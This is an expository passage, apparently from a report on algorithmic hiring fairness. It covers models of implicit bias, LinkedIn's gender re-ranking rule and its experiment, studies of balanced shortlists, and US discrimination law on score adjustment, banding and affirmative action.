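In another simulation, the researchers assumed that the exam underrated women, and adjusted women's scores until their average equaled the men's. On the original scores, women would take about 10% of 10,000 places. Reserving a minimum of between 11% and 19.4% of places for women raised the average true ability of those admitted, and 15% raised it most. Women were about 25% of the test takers, but the best minimum was well below that even with equal averages, because men's scores were more spread out, which put more men at the very top.

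The model also covers people who belong to more than one undervalued group, by multiplying the biases. If evaluators rate women at 80% of their potential and Black candidates at 80% of theirs, they rate a Black woman at 64% of hers. *Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (2022) studies this problem for selections with reserved places.

Celis and colleagues acknowledge that a hiring manager who is biased against a group can decline to hire from it, even if the ranking must include a minimum number of its members.

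### Two assumptions about what scores mean

The outcome test and the models of implicit bias lead to opposite advice mainly because they rest on different assumptions about the data. Zehlike and colleagues describe two extreme positions, drawn from work by Sorelle Friedler and others. The first, "what you see is what you get", is that scores reflect people's real qualities nearly accurately, and the second, "we are all equal", is that differences between groups' scores come from biased measurement.

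The survey's example is the SAT, an American college entrance test. In 2015, Black students averaged 428 on the math section and white students 534. Someone who accepts the first assumption will read the gap as a difference in readiness for college, while someone who accepts the second will blame the schools and the test. Students who can afford test preparation may also get scores that overstate their potential, so the test could predict success less accurately for some groups than for others.

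Data can't fully settle whether a ranking is accurate for each group, because nobody can observe true ability directly, only imperfect measures of it. But better evidence can narrow the disagreement. If women consistently do better work than men with the same score, by a measure both sides trust, the score underrates women.

Unequal treatment can also lower people's skill, not just their scores. A woman whose last employer refused to train her may be a worse programmer today than an equally talented man who was trained, and an accurate programming test will then give her a lower score. The fairness of that score depends on whether the employer is trying to judge her present skill or what she could do with training. Kleinberg and Raghavan's model is about future potential over a career. I expect many disputes about biased scores are partly about this difference between present skill and potential.

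### Why calibration and equal representation conflict

Even if the scores are perfectly accurate, the two groups can be selected at different rates. In the earlier bell-curve example, group B's average is 0.2 standard deviations below group A's, so an employer that selects 10% of A will select 6.9% of B. That is a ratio of 0.69, and calibration does not raise it.

To select 10% of each group, the employer would have to lower B's cut-off from 1.28 to 1.08. Members of B who score between the two cut-offs would then be selected, while members of A with the same scores, and so the same expected performance, would not. Adding 0.2 to every B score and using a single cut-off of 1.28 would select the same people, but the same adjusted score would then go with lower average performance in B than in A.

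Roth and colleagues note that a rule can be unbiased in their sense and still select groups at different rates if the groups' outcomes have different distributions. A rule can be unbiased and select groups at equal rates if the distributions are the same. Equal averages are not enough, as the five men at the top of the table of calibrated scores show.

Removing a feature from the model doesn't necessarily resolve the conflict. In the earlier example of a score based on memory and speed, dropping speed gave women an impact ratio of 1.0 at every cut-off. If speed has nothing to do with the job, dropping it improves both the ratio and the accuracy of the score. If speed matters as much as memory, women will on average perform worse than men with the same memory score, so the new score overrates women. The impact ratio is the same in both cases, and only evidence about the job can show which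 one applies.

### Combining the tests before deployment

Raghavan and Kim propose keeping tests of selection rates and adding three others before an employer uses a model.

- **Predictive validity:** how accurately the model predicts outcomes overall. For a score, they suggest a measure that covers every cut-off (the area under the ROC curve, which for yes-or-no outcomes equals pairwise accuracy) along with error rates at the cut-off the employer intends to use. For a ranking, they suggest standard measures of search quality.
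- **Differential validity:** the same results for each group separately.
- **Calibration:** whether people from different groups with the same score have different outcomes.

Raghavan and Kim would test accuracy for each group before deployment because developers usually have outcomes for the people in their training data. Once the model is in use, the employer never learns how rejected applicants would have performed. But the people in the training data may differ from those who later apply, so Raghavan and Kim would also keep checking selection rates among actual applicants.

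Combining a test of selection rates with a test of validity makes sense because each can catch problems the other misses. A random-number generator can pass the selection-rate test, but it will fail the validity test. If a model trained on prejudiced ratings passes the validity test, a gap in selection rates may still prompt someone to ask where the ratings came from. Raghavan and Kim also want firms to document their data and check whether the best predictive model differs sharply between groups, which can be a sign of biased outcomes.

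Getting the outcomes will be harder than the proposal suggests. Training data often cover only people an employer has already hired, so rejected applicants are still missing. The data may also lack any measure of job performance, as with the Pymetrics models. Platforms are better placed to collect complete outcomes. InstaJobs had outcomes for everyone it notified, so Roth and colleagues could test accuracy after deployment, though only for applications and recruiters' attention.

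Small samples are another obstacle. Suppose that, among people with the same score, 60% of men and 70% of women do well. A z-test would need about 182 people of each sex at that score to reach the usual threshold of 2.0. Few employers have that many hires in one job, let alone at one score, and the numbers get smaller for each racial group. Pooling jobs would enlarge the sample but could hide differences between them, as it did at Pymetrics.

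Raghavan and Kim set no pass mark for the combined results. They don't want a good audit to protect a firm from later legal claims, because that would give firms more reason to choose data that made their models look good. If the impact ratio for women is low and there is evidence that the score underrates them, the employer has reason to correct the score, which should improve both results. If the ratio is low but the score is calibrated, the employer has to decide whether it trusts the outcomes and how much accuracy, if any, it would give up for a more balanced list.

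## What re-ranking has done in practice

In 2018, LinkedIn began reordering recruiters' search results so that men and women appear in proportion to their numbers among the people who match the search. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019) describe the method and LinkedIn's experiment with it in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*. They call LinkedIn's system the first large-scale one of its kind in hiring.

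### How LinkedIn fills each rank

LinkedIn sets a new target for each search, based on who matches the recruiter's criteria. If 32,000 men and 48,000 women match, the target share for women is 60%, whatever their share of LinkedIn's members. Geyik and colleagues treat everyone who matches as qualified, so the rule is meant to give qualified men and women the same chance of appearing near the top.

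For a group with a target share of p, the rule sets a minimum and a maximum for every prefix:

⌊p × k⌋ ≤ members of the group in the top k ≤ ⌈p × k⌉

The brackets on the left mean rounding down, and those on the right mean rounding up. The software fills the list from the top with a greedy algorithm, which makes the best choice at each step without looking ahead.

1. At rank k, check whether any group is below its minimum. If so, take the highest-scoring remaining candidate from the groups that are.
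2. Otherwise, take the highest-scoring remaining candidate from any group that is still below its maximum.
3. Move to the next rank.

On the twenty-candidate list, the target for women is one-half. Either sex may hold the first place, so the top man keeps it. The top two must include a woman, so the woman at rank five moves up to second. At rank three both sexes are eligible again, and the second man has the higher score. The top four must include two women, so the woman at rank six comes next. Continuing in this way gives:

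M W M W M W M W M W M W M W M W M W M W

The top ten contains the same ten people, and nobody below rank ten moves. But an employer who interviews the top four now meets two women instead of none, and the men who were third and fourth drop to fifth and seventh. FA\*IR, which allows for chance, moved only one woman into the top four. With a target of one-half, LinkedIn's rule always fills each pair of ranks with one man and one woman, and their scores decide only which comes first, so the top four would still include two women if the women had scored far lower.

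Geyik and colleagues preferred this to a significance test partly because it is easier to explain. For example, a recruiter who knows the gender mix of sales associates in Anchorage, Alaska, will see the same mix at the top of the results. They reordered the output instead of retraining the model because the same code then works with any model and can run after other adjustments, such as removing people who already work for the recruiter's company.

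### When there are more than three groups

Geyik and colleagues proved that the greedy rule always meets its minimums with two or three groups, provided each has enough candidates, but it can fail with four. For example, an employer that combines sex with two age bands might set targets of 35%, 35%, 15% and 15% for the four groups. No group has a minimum at the first two ranks, so if the highest scorers are in the two smallest groups, those groups take both places. At rank three, each of the two larger groups is due one person, but only one place is available.

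When no group is below its minimum, two of the alternatives favor the group whose minimum will rise soonest, so in this example the two larger groups would take the first two places. A third method adds a person from a group each time that group's minimum rises. That person can move up past lower-scoring candidates, as long as this pushes nobody below the last rank at which they would still satisfy their own group's minimum. Geyik and colleagues proved that this method works for any number of groups.

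LinkedIn compared the re-ranking methods on a million simulated rankings for each number of groups from two to ten. The greedy rule failed to meet the minimum representation for groups more often as the number of groups grew, while the other methods always met it. But the greedy rule kept the highest-scoring candidates nearest the top. LinkedIn chose it because it needed to balance only gender.

### LinkedIn's experiment

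For three weeks in 2018, LinkedIn showed the reordered results to a randomly chosen half of its Recruiter users and the original results to the other half. Hundreds of thousands of users took part.

| Measure | Original order | Reordered |
|---|---|---|
| Searches with representative results | 33% | 95% |
| Average MinSkew for the top 100 | −0.259 | −0.011 |
| Messages that recruiters sent | Baseline | No significant change (within 1%) |
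| Messages that candidates accepted | Baseline | No significant change (within 1%) |

A search counts as representative if every gender meets its minimum at every prefix. Since the software enforces those same minimums, the rise to 95% mainly shows that it worked as designed. The measure is also too strict to show much about bias in the original order, because a random shuffle of the twenty-candidate list would pass at every prefix only about 0.6% of the time.

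MinSkew is the logarithm of a group's share of the top k divided by its target share, for whichever group does worst. Geyik and colleagues define it with natural logarithms, and by that definition −0.259 means that the worse-off gender had about 77% of its target share. But their worked example gives the skew for half the target share as −0.3, which is the base-10 logarithm. If the experiment also used base 10, the worse-off gender had 55% of its target share. Chance accounts for some of the original gap, since 100 people drawn at random from a large pool that is half women would have an average MinSkew of about −0.085 with natural logarithms.

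The results don't show which gender gained, because MinSkew treats a shortage of men and a shortage of women alike. The experiment also didn't measure who was hired or whether recruiters wrote to more women. The total number of messages could have stayed the same whether recruiters contacted the women who had moved up or skipped them. Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2023), in *Hiring with Algorithmic Fairness Constraints*, make the same point about outcomes for underrepresented candidates. The steady totals are still useful evidence that recruiters did not find the reordered lists noticeably worse. LinkedIn later gave the reordered results to all Recruiter users worldwide.

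### Whether the rule still runs

LinkedIn attributed the original problem to software that ranked people partly by how likely they were to apply for a job or answer a recruiter. According to MIT Technology Review's *LinkedIn’s job-matching AI was biased. The company’s solution?* (2021), this led the system to refer more men, who are often more aggressive in seeking new jobs. The InstaJobs study described earlier found that scores in a different LinkedIn product had the opposite error and underrated men.

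In August 2022 LinkedIn announced another feature for Recruiter, "Diversity Nudges". Thier (2022), in *Corporate America is still too male*, describes a notification that alerts recruiters when the gender mix of a talent pool is unbalanced. The nudge also suggests changes to the search filters, so it affects who is in the pool but not how they are ordered. Behzad and colleagues never saw a nudge in their searches.

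LinkedIn does not appear to have publicly confirmed that the 2018 rule still runs in 2026. The best recent evidence is the audit by Behzad and colleagues, who collected their data between December 2024 and May 2025. They think LinkedIn probably still uses some kind of demographic reordering, because the gap between men and women shrinks further down the list. This is weak evidence because, as noted earlier, such gaps tend to shrink with depth anyway.

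They also found signs that the rule, if it is still in use, does less than LinkedIn reported. In 12 searches with nearly complete lists, MinSkew was significantly below −0.011 at ranks 25, 50, 75 and 100, and women were the underrepresented group at every cut-off. The published rule alone could produce part of this shortfall. If women are 10% of the pool and tend to score lower, the rule does not have to show a woman until rank ten. At rank 25 it requires only two women, although the target is 2.5, which gives a MinSkew of −0.22. A shortfall of at least one whole person would be much better evidence that LinkedIn had changed or dropped the rule, although differences in how LinkedIn and the auditors infer gender could also cause one.

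When the auditors repeated searches over five days, they also found that women dropped out of the top 25 and the top 50 about seven percentage points more often than men. Some may have found jobs, but the auditors could not tell. LinkedIn's rule would not prevent this difference, because it balances each list separately and can replace one woman with another.

### Choosing from a balanced slate

Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *What You See Is What You Get?*, tested how changing the gender mix of a candidate list affects whom people choose. They recruited more than 4,900 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read eight short biographies for one of 14 professions and ranked the best four to recommend to a friend. The researchers wrote the biographies to be about equally strong and assigned male or female names and pronouns at random. Two,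 four or six of the eight candidates were women, with 100 participants for each version in each profession.

When half the candidates were women, choices in ten of the 14 professions did not differ significantly from chance. Women received 53% of the recommendations for software engineers and 50% for plumbers, although they make up 19% and 3.5% of those workforces. The exceptions were obstetrician-gynecologists, nannies, dermatologists and urologists. Women received 60% of the recommendations for obstetrician-gynecologists, and 16 participants chose four women, compared with the one or two participants expected by chance. Changing the number of women on the list did not remove this preference for female obstetrician-gynecologists, which came mainly from female participants.

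The evidence of bias against women is weaker. Women received 47% of the recommendations for urologists, and nearly all of the statistical significance comes from six participants who chose no women, when only 1.4 would be expected to do so by chance. The test Peng and colleagues used is unreliable when expected counts are this small.

Peng and colleagues also report that bias disappeared when they counted only first choices. But women were 59% of first choices for obstetrician-gynecologists, almost the same as their 60% of all four choices. The first-choice result is not significant because it rests on 100 choices instead of 400.

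The participants were not recruiters, and they chose among candidates of equal quality. If candidates are equally good and the chooser has no preference, doubling the number of women on the slate will double the number chosen. But software that reorders a real list moves up women with lower scores, and an employer who can see the weaknesses behind those scores may pass those women over.

### Fair ranking and employers' preferences

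In *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (2020), Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju tested LinkedIn's method on lists of real workers from TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. They asked 1,079 Mechanical Turk participants to rank their top four of ten workers for each of three jobs: moving assistance, event staffing and shopping. Each list had seven men and three women, with most of the women in the bottom half. Participants saw the workers in TaskRabbit's order, in random order, or reordered with a target of 42% women, women's share of workers on the site.

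| Job | Women's share of first choices: TaskRabbit order | Random order | Reordered | Women's share of all four choices: TaskRabbit order | Random order | Reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | 10.3% | 22.0% | 27.7% | 23.3% | 27.3% | 28.5% |
| Event staffing | 15.6% | 22.3% | 28.7% | 29.9% | 30.5% | 32.4% |
| Shopping | 20.7% | 24.5% | 27.8% | 28.5% | 31.3% | 32.9% |

Reordering had a large effect on first choices but a small one on the full set of four. This suggests that it would help women more when an employer hires one person than when the employer interviews several. A random order achieved more than half of the gain in first choices for every job, without using anyone's gender.

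The reordered lists put the three women at ranks two, four and six. The greedy rule published by Geyik and colleagues would have put them at three, five and eight, because it places higher-scoring men first until a minimum for women requires a change. The experiment therefore tested a somewhat stronger intervention than the published rule.

The workers' records also affected the results. On one list, the three women had records much like the men's, but TaskRabbit had ranked them at the bottom. Reordering the list raised women's share of the four choices for moving jobs from 11.9% to 21.6%. On another list, the women had completed far fewer tasks than most of the men, and their share rose only from 16.5% to 18.4%.

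Sühr and colleagues also tested for gender preferences by swapping the sexes, so that three men appeared among seven women with the same records as before. On the reordered lists, the three men received 30.9% of the choices for the moving job, compared with 28.5% when the same three workers were listed as women. For event staffing, the men received 27.6% and the women 32.4%. Participants seem to have preferred men for moving and women for event staffing, and reordering did not remove either preference. Most said they had not considered gender, while a few wrote that they had favored one sex for one job and made up for it in another.

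The researchers chose lists with plenty of room for improvement, so the average effect on TaskRabbit would probably be smaller. But all ten workers fitted on one page, and reordering might matter more on a longer list.

### Why a balanced shortlist may not change who is hired

A balanced shortlist can lead to unbalanced hiring even if the hiring manager has no preference about gender. Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025), in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, explain this with a two-stage model. An algorithm scores the applicants and shortlists equal numbers of men and women. A manager then scores the people on the shortlist and chooses the best, regardless of gender. The shortlist's effect on who is hired depends on how closely the two sets of scores agree.

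Suppose seven men and three women apply for one job, and the two groups are equally able. The algorithm shortlists the two best men and the two best women.

- If the manager scores people exactly as the algorithm does, the job goes to whoever had the highest score of all ten. That person would have been on the shortlist anyway, so a woman still gets the job 30% of the time.
- If the manager's scores are unrelated to the algorithm's, each of the four has an equal chance, and a woman gets the job 50% of the time.
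- If the manager agrees completely with the algorithm for 43% of openings and judges independently for the rest, the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.43. A woman then gets the job 0.43 × 30% + 0.57 × 50% = 41% of the time.

With longer shortlists, the cause is the difference in pass marks. If 70 men and 30 women apply and ten of each make the shortlist, the algorithm has taken the top third of the women but only the top seventh of the men. The shortlisted women will have lower scores on average, and a manager who values the qualities being scored will tend to choose the men. Anyone who looked only at the shortlist and the hires might wrongly accuse the manager of bias.

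Close agreement between the algorithm and the manager can also make hiring less accurate. If both predict performance equally well, combining their judgments is more useful when they draw on different evidence, so an interview that tests what the résumé has already shown adds little.

Parasurama and Ipeirotis estimated the correlation from records of about 799,000 applicants for 3,608 jobs at eight US technology companies. They trained one model to predict from a résumé who would pass the first screen, and another to predict whom the hiring manager would advance after the first interview. The average correlation between the two models' scores was 0.43. They then simulated a balanced shortlist for jobs where women made up less than half of the applicants.

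| Job category | Correlation | Women among applicants | Women on the shortlist | Women among simulated finalists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering and technical | 0.45 | 23% | 50% | 36% |
| Finance and accounting | 0.49 | 35% | 50% | 45% |
| Legal and public relations | 0.35 | 35% | 50% | 44% |
| Human resources | 0.40 | 41% | 50% | 46% |
| All jobs | 0.43 | 31% | 50% | 41% |

Parasurama and Ipeirotis describe the overall improvement as modest and single out engineering as a field where the policy has limited effect. Engineering ends with the lowest share of women, but its gain of 13 percentage points is the largest in any category. Correlation also explains less of the difference between fields than one might expect from their theory. Finance and legal jobs start with the same share of women and end almost level, even though their correlations are quite different. The relationship is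 clearer among individual jobs. In a regression on 254 postings, an increase in the correlation from 0.2 to 0.5 is associated with a fall of about eight percentage points in women's share of finalists.

These estimates may be too pessimistic about balanced shortlists. Both models used only résumés and job descriptions, while a real manager also learns from the interview, which should make the manager's judgments less similar to the algorithm's. However, the simulation assumes that managers don't react to the policy, for instance by doubting women they think the software has favored. The finalists are also people who would pass the first interview, and some would not receive an offer.

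An employer could instead shortlist equal numbers of men and women whom the manager is predicted to rate similarly, as Parasurama and Ipeirotis propose. In their simulations, this produced the highest share of women among those hired, with little loss of quality. But they had no records of job performance, so they generated the measure of quality artificially. The method would also need a good prediction of each manager's judgment, and their model of managers' decisions was much less accurate than their model of the first screen.

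The target in LinkedIn's rule is women's share of the pool rather than one-half, and the same simulations suggest that such a target can reduce the number of women hired. Women at these companies were already passing the first screen at a higher rate than men, so matching the shortlist to the applicant pool lowered women's share of the shortlist.

Facebook had trouble with the second stage even when people drew up the shortlists. Parasurama and Ipeirotis recount from press reports that in 2016 it gave recruiters an extra point for each hire who added to the company's diversity. The managers who made the final decisions had no such incentive and turned down many candidates who would have added to it. Many recruiters eventually went back to their usual methods.

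## Whether a list may lawfully be reordered by group

Most of the re-ranking methods described so far use each candidate's group to set the order. For example, when FA\*IR moved a woman into the top four of the twenty-candidate list, the man she displaced would have kept his place if he had been a woman. That looks like disparate treatment, the part of discrimination law that Raghavan and colleagues call relatively straightforward.

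Doing nothing also carries a risk, because a low impact ratio can lead to a disparate impact claim. *Don't let Ricci v. DeStefano Hold You Back* (Salem, Desai and Gupta, 2022) calls this dilemma the hiring paradox. In September 2020, Microsoft settled with OFCCP for $3 million over hiring disparities that affected Asian applicants. At about the same time, OFCCP wrote to the company because its plan to double the number of Black managers and senior staff might discriminate by race.

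### Within-group scoring

The conflict is older than hiring software. The US Employment Service used the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB) to refer job seekers to employers. Black test takers averaged about one standard deviation below white test takers. If both groups' scores followed bell curves of equal spread, a cut-off score that selected the top 10% of white applicants would select 1.1% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.11.

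The Employment Service responded by reporting each person's standing within his or her own group. The National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting* describes the procedure.

1. Combine the person's results on cognitive, perceptual and psychomotor tests into a score for each of five families of jobs.
2. Compare each score with those of a sample of workers from the same group (Black, Hispanic or everyone else) and convert it to a percentile.
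3. Refer applicants in order of percentile, without telling the employer which group anyone belongs to.

In one job family, a Black applicant with a raw score of 283 and a white applicant with 327 both had a reported score of 70.

This solves the problem of the moving cut-off. In any group, 30% of people score above the group's own 70th percentile and 10% above its 90th, so:

selection rate of every group at a percentile cut-off of c = 1 − c/100

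The impact ratio is 1.0 wherever the employer stops, if the comparison samples resemble the applicants and the numbers are large. On the twenty-candidate list, the best man ties with the best woman, the second-best man with the second-best woman, and so on. Breaking the ties by original score gives M W M W all the way down, the same order that LinkedIn's rule produces with a target of one-half.

### The case for adjusting the scores

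A National Academy of Sciences committee reviewed the practice and, in a 1988 interim report, called within-group scoring an effective way to balance productivity and racial equity. It later recommended that some form of score adjustment continue, mainly because the test predicted job performance only modestly, with a correlation of about 0.30 with supervisors' ratings.

The committee illustrated the problem with 136 carpenters already on the job, using arbitrary pass marks for the test and the ratings.

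| Carpenters | Good workers who passed | Good workers who failed | Poor workers who passed | Poor workers who failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60 | 11 | 9 | 11 |
| Black | 8 | 8 | 5 | 24 |

In a sample of 136 carpenters, 13% of the white carpenters who passed the test and 38% of the Black carpenters who passed were poor workers, so by this measure the test was too lenient toward Black carpenters. But in the same sample, the test would have excluded half of the good Black workers and only 15% of the good white ones. The committee thought that for the test to be used fairly, its errors must at least not fall more heavily on groups already burdened by discrimination.

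Under the bell-curve model, if the test predicts equally well for both groups, a gap of one standard deviation in scores and a correlation of 0.30 between scores and performance imply a gap of about 0.3 standard deviations in performance. An employer who could see future performance and took the best 10% of white applicants would then take 5.7% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.57. By this standard, the ratio of 0.11 from ranking by raw score is much too low, and the ratio of 1.0 from within-group scoring is too high. The committee also found that a single formula for everyone slightly overpredicted Black workers' performance, which would make the true ratio somewhat lower than 0.57.

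The committee had reservations about how the Employment Service reported the scores. An employer who saw two scores of 70 could easily assume that both people had done equally well on the test, or would do equally well in the job. Some applicants might also claim minority status to get a higher score. William Bradford Reynolds, a former head of the Justice Department's civil rights division, had a more basic objection, that within-group scoring was intentional racial discrimination.

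### The 1991 ban

Congress sided with the critics in section 106 of the Civil Rights Act of 1991. The section forbids adjusting scores on employment-related tests, using different cut-offs or "otherwise alter[ing] the results" on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The ban covers both the selection and the referral of applicants or candidates.

The ban plainly covers a vendor that scores applicants on games or test questions and then adds points for one sex. It is less clear whether the ban covers a recruiter's search results. People on LinkedIn don't take a test to appear in a search, and Congress wrote "tests" rather than the broader "selection procedures" of the 1978 Guidelines. Re-ranking software can also change the order of candidates without changing their scores.

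The last of these points is weak. The order of referral was what mattered to a job seeker who took the GATB, and a minimum for women in the top ten has the same effect as a lower cut-off for women whenever it changes the list. The argument that a search ranking isn't a test is better, and it is stronger for a search of people who never applied than for a score given to each applicant's résumé. But an employer that won on this argument would escape only section 106, and Title VII's general ban on disparate treatment would still apply.

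It is also unclear whether the law allows adjustments that make a score more accurate. In the earlier example of calibration, 60% of men and 75% of women with a score of 0.6 did well in the job. Adding 0.15 to those women's scores would correct the error but would also adjust scores by sex. Portland State University's *Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification*, a set of class notes, calls the ban open to interpretation. According to the notes, the ban prohibits after-the-fact adjustments made solely to remove adverse impact, but an employer may take group membership into account if this improves accuracy without increasing adverse impact. Section 106 contains no such exception, so relying on one would be a real risk for an employer. It would be safer to look for better evidence of the women's abilities and use the same kind of evidence for every candidate.

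Employers have not always followed the literal wording either. Law enforcement agencies often set different pass marks for men and women on tests of strength or speed so that roughly equal shares of each pass.

### *Ricci v. DeStefano*

The Supreme Court considered a related problem in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, used exams to decide which firefighters to consider for promotion, and in what order. Among candidates for lieutenant, 25 of 43 white, 6 of 19 Black and 3 of 15 Hispanic firefighters passed. The impact ratios were 0.54 for Black and 0.34 for Hispanic candidates. On the captain's exam, both groups had a ratio of 0.59. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact suit, and firefighters who had done well sued.

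The Court held that the city had engaged in disparate treatment by rejecting the results because of race. An employer may do this to avoid disparate impact liability only if it has a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable. Ratios far below four-fifths were not enough, because they concern only the first step of a disparate impact case. The Court also reasoned from the 1991 ban that if an employer can't rescore a test by race, it can't take the larger step of discarding the test to get a better racial balance.

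An employer that reorders a list only because its impact ratio is 0.5 would therefore have a poor defense. It would need evidence that the score does not measure what the job requires, or that a better procedure was available. An employer with that evidence would usually do better to replace the score than to keep it and reorder the candidates.

*Ricci* also contains the best argument for acting before a test is given. The Court did not object to an employer considering, at that stage, how to design the test so that people of every race have a fair chance. New Haven had paid $100,000 to consultants, who deliberately interviewed and surveyed a disproportionate number of minority firefighters so that the exam would not unintentionally favor white candidates. Salem and colleagues note that the Court described these efforts with approval.

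### Building a model and ordering people

*Ricci* suggests testing any method by changing only a candidate's recorded sex and checking whether the candidate's place changes.

| Method | When it uses group data | Could recorded sex change a candidate's place? |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing selection rates | After the ranking | No |
| Dropping or reweighting a feature for everyone | While building the model | No |
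| Shuffling candidates with close scores | Never | No |
| Within-group percentiles | While scoring each person | Yes |
| Minimums for each prefix | While ordering each list | Yes |

The second row covers the corrections that vendors such as HireVue and Pymetrics make to a model before selling it. At that stage, no candidate has earned a place that a correction could take away.

The Office of Legal Counsel would not accept this distinction. In its June 2026 opinion, it argues that even a neutral step is intentional discrimination if the purpose is to change the racial balance. Under this reasoning, a vendor that halved the weight on speed to raise one racial group's ratio would be discriminating against the others. The office also cites a 2011 appeals court decision that extended *Ricci*'s reasoning to sex.

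Its authority for the broad claim is weak. It relies on a 2026 voting rights decision and Justice Samuel Alito's dissent from the Court's refusal to hear a school admissions case, neither of which decided how an employer may design a hiring test. The claim is also hard to reconcile with Title VII, under which an employer can lose a case by refusing an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. To comply, an employer must be able to compare how the alternatives affect each group and choose the one with less disparate impact. The Montgomery County schools case now before the Supreme Court raises a similar question about neutral policies under the Constitution, and a broad ruling for the parents would make vendors' repairs harder to defend.

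### Algorithmic affirmative action

Some legal scholars defend going further and letting software use a candidate's group directly. The law professor Jason Bent called this "algorithmic affirmative action" in the title of a 2020 article. The defense rests mainly on two Supreme Court decisions about voluntary affirmative action plans. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), the Court upheld a plan that reserved half the places in a training program for Black workers until their share of skilled jobs matched their share of the local workforce. In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), it upheld a California county agency's decision to promote a woman with an interview score of 73 over a man with 75. Both were among seven candidates who scored above the minimum of 70, and sex was one of several factors in the decision.

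In *Johnson*, the Court allowed the employer to act on a conspicuous imbalance in a traditionally segregated job category without admitting that it had broken the law. The employer's plan reserved no positions, and its purpose was to attain a balanced workforce rather than to maintain one. The Court added that the man passed over had no absolute entitlement to the promotion.

Salem and colleagues argue that a screening algorithm can fit this model because it determines who gets an interview rather than who gets a job, and nobody studies for it as the New Haven firefighters studied for their exam. In their view, an employer with evidence that its screening holds women or minorities back should be able to design a tool that takes this into account, so long as everyone selected then competes on the same terms.

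This argument is fair for some tools, but it gives little support to a fixed minimum at every prefix. LinkedIn's published rule takes its target from the people who match a search, regardless of the makeup of the employer's workforce. It has no end date, so it would continue to apply after the employer had reached balance. The Court in *Johnson* also approved of weighing sex along with a candidate's other qualifications, whereas a binding minimum overrides the score. Writing the rule before anyone is scored is not enough either, since the Employment Service also adopted within-group scoring in advance and Congress still banned it.

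Software also makes the injured person easy to identify. Unlike New Haven's firefighters, who knew the city had discarded their exam results, a candidate whom an algorithm moves from fourth to fifth will not know it. But the vendor may have both versions of the list, and a court could order the vendor to produce them.

*Using Algorithms to Tame Discrimination* (Desai, Gupta and Salem, 2023) distinguishes affirmative action plans from diversity plans, which matters to companies with public hiring goals. An affirmative action plan responds to barriers or to a demonstrated imbalance. A diversity plan may have only a business purpose, such as attracting talent, and its legal status is much less clear.

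### Bands and partial orders

An employer can sometimes get a more balanced list by admitting that its scores are imprecise. Banding treats scores as tied if the difference between them is small enough to be measurement error. A common formula is:

width of band = 1.96 × standard deviation of scores × √[2 × (1 − reliability)]

Reliability measures how consistently the test measures people, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a standard deviation of 10 points and a reliability of 0.9, the band is 8.8 points wide, so a candidate who scores 87 counts as tied with one who scores 95.

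Courts have accepted banding in several civil service cases. In *Kirkland v. New York State Department of Correctional Services* (1983), the appeals court for New York approved zones of scores based on the exam's likely error. It reasoned that strict rank order was the main cause of the adverse impact and that small differences in score indicated little about merit. Salem and colleagues cite later decisions that also accepted banding, from Boston in 1998 and Lynn, Massachusetts, in 2005.

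The band itself treats everyone alike, so the legal risk lies in how the employer chooses within it. Suppose the five men and three women at the top of the twenty-candidate list form one band, as in the earlier example of a tie, and the employer can interview four of them. Drawing lots gives women 1.5 of the four places on average and leaves them with none about 7% of the time. Taking the women first gives them three places, but this is an explicit preference for women and would need something like *Johnson* to support it.

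Bands also have arbitrary edges. If the band below a top score of 95 ends at 87, a candidate with 86 falls outside it, even though the difference between 86 and 87 is too small to be meaningful. Salem and colleagues propose a partial order instead, which ranks one candidate above another only where the evidence supports it. In their example, three candidates score 82, 68 and 67, the scores are accurate to within three points, and the employer can interview two. The candidate with 82 is clearly ahead and gets an interview. The other two are too close to rank, so the employer chooses between them at random rather than always rejecting the one with 67.

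Their more ambitious version lets the uncertainty differ from person to person. Suppose a model has seen few nonbinary people in its training data. It might score a nonbinary candidate (Max) at 80 to 90, a man (Adam) at 85 to 87, and a woman (Trisha) at 92 to 95. Trisha ranks above both, but Max and Adam can't be ranked against each other. Salem and colleagues stress that this sets no quota, and that the final selection may be less proportional than one based on raw scores.

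Still, if Max's range is wide because of Max's gender, gender affects Max's place, and the method fails the test in the table above. The paper relies on *Johnson* for this step. The 1991 ban may be a harder obstacle if the score comes from a test. Software could avoid the problem by basing the range on how unusual a candidate's work history is, or on groupings it finds without using protected traits.

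In practice, two reasonable ways of calculating the ranges can select different people, and a cautious hiring committee might reject someone because their range is wide. If the ranges are very wide, the employer chooses mostly by lot.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that Title VII protects members of majority and minority groups equally, and rejected the additional burden that several appeals courts had placed on majority-group plaintiffs. A man who loses an interview because of a representation constraint can now sue anywhere in the country on the same terms as a woman. The decision did not overrule *Weber* or *Johnson*, although the Office of Legal Counsel suggests that they are inconsistent with the logic of *Ames*.

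The second change concerns the EEOC's 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action. They allowed an employer that found actual or potential adverse impact in its own practices to adopt goals, timetables and other measures that took account of race or sex. Under the guidelines, a low impact ratio could therefore justify a group-conscious plan, although *Ricci* later required much more. An employer with a written, dated plan that followed the guidelines in good faith could raise that as a defense under section 713(b) of Title VII.

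The EEOC voted to withdraw the guidelines on June 29, 2026, saying that they conflicted with the text of Title VII and with later Supreme Court decisions (EEOC, 2026). DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, explains that employers can still use the good-faith defense for actions taken before the withdrawal, but not for later ones. Employers may lose little in practice, since the EEOC could find no court decision in which the guidelines had protected an employer. The commission expressly took no position on whether *Weber* and *Johnson* are still good law, and left that question to the Justice Department.

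Government contractors have lost another reason to use group targets. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Executive Order 11246, which had required them to take affirmative action, and in August 2026 a final rule removed the regulations under it (Federal Register, 2026). Contractors still have separate duties toward people with disabilities and protected veterans, so a vendor can't assume that the law treats every group in a representation constraint alike.

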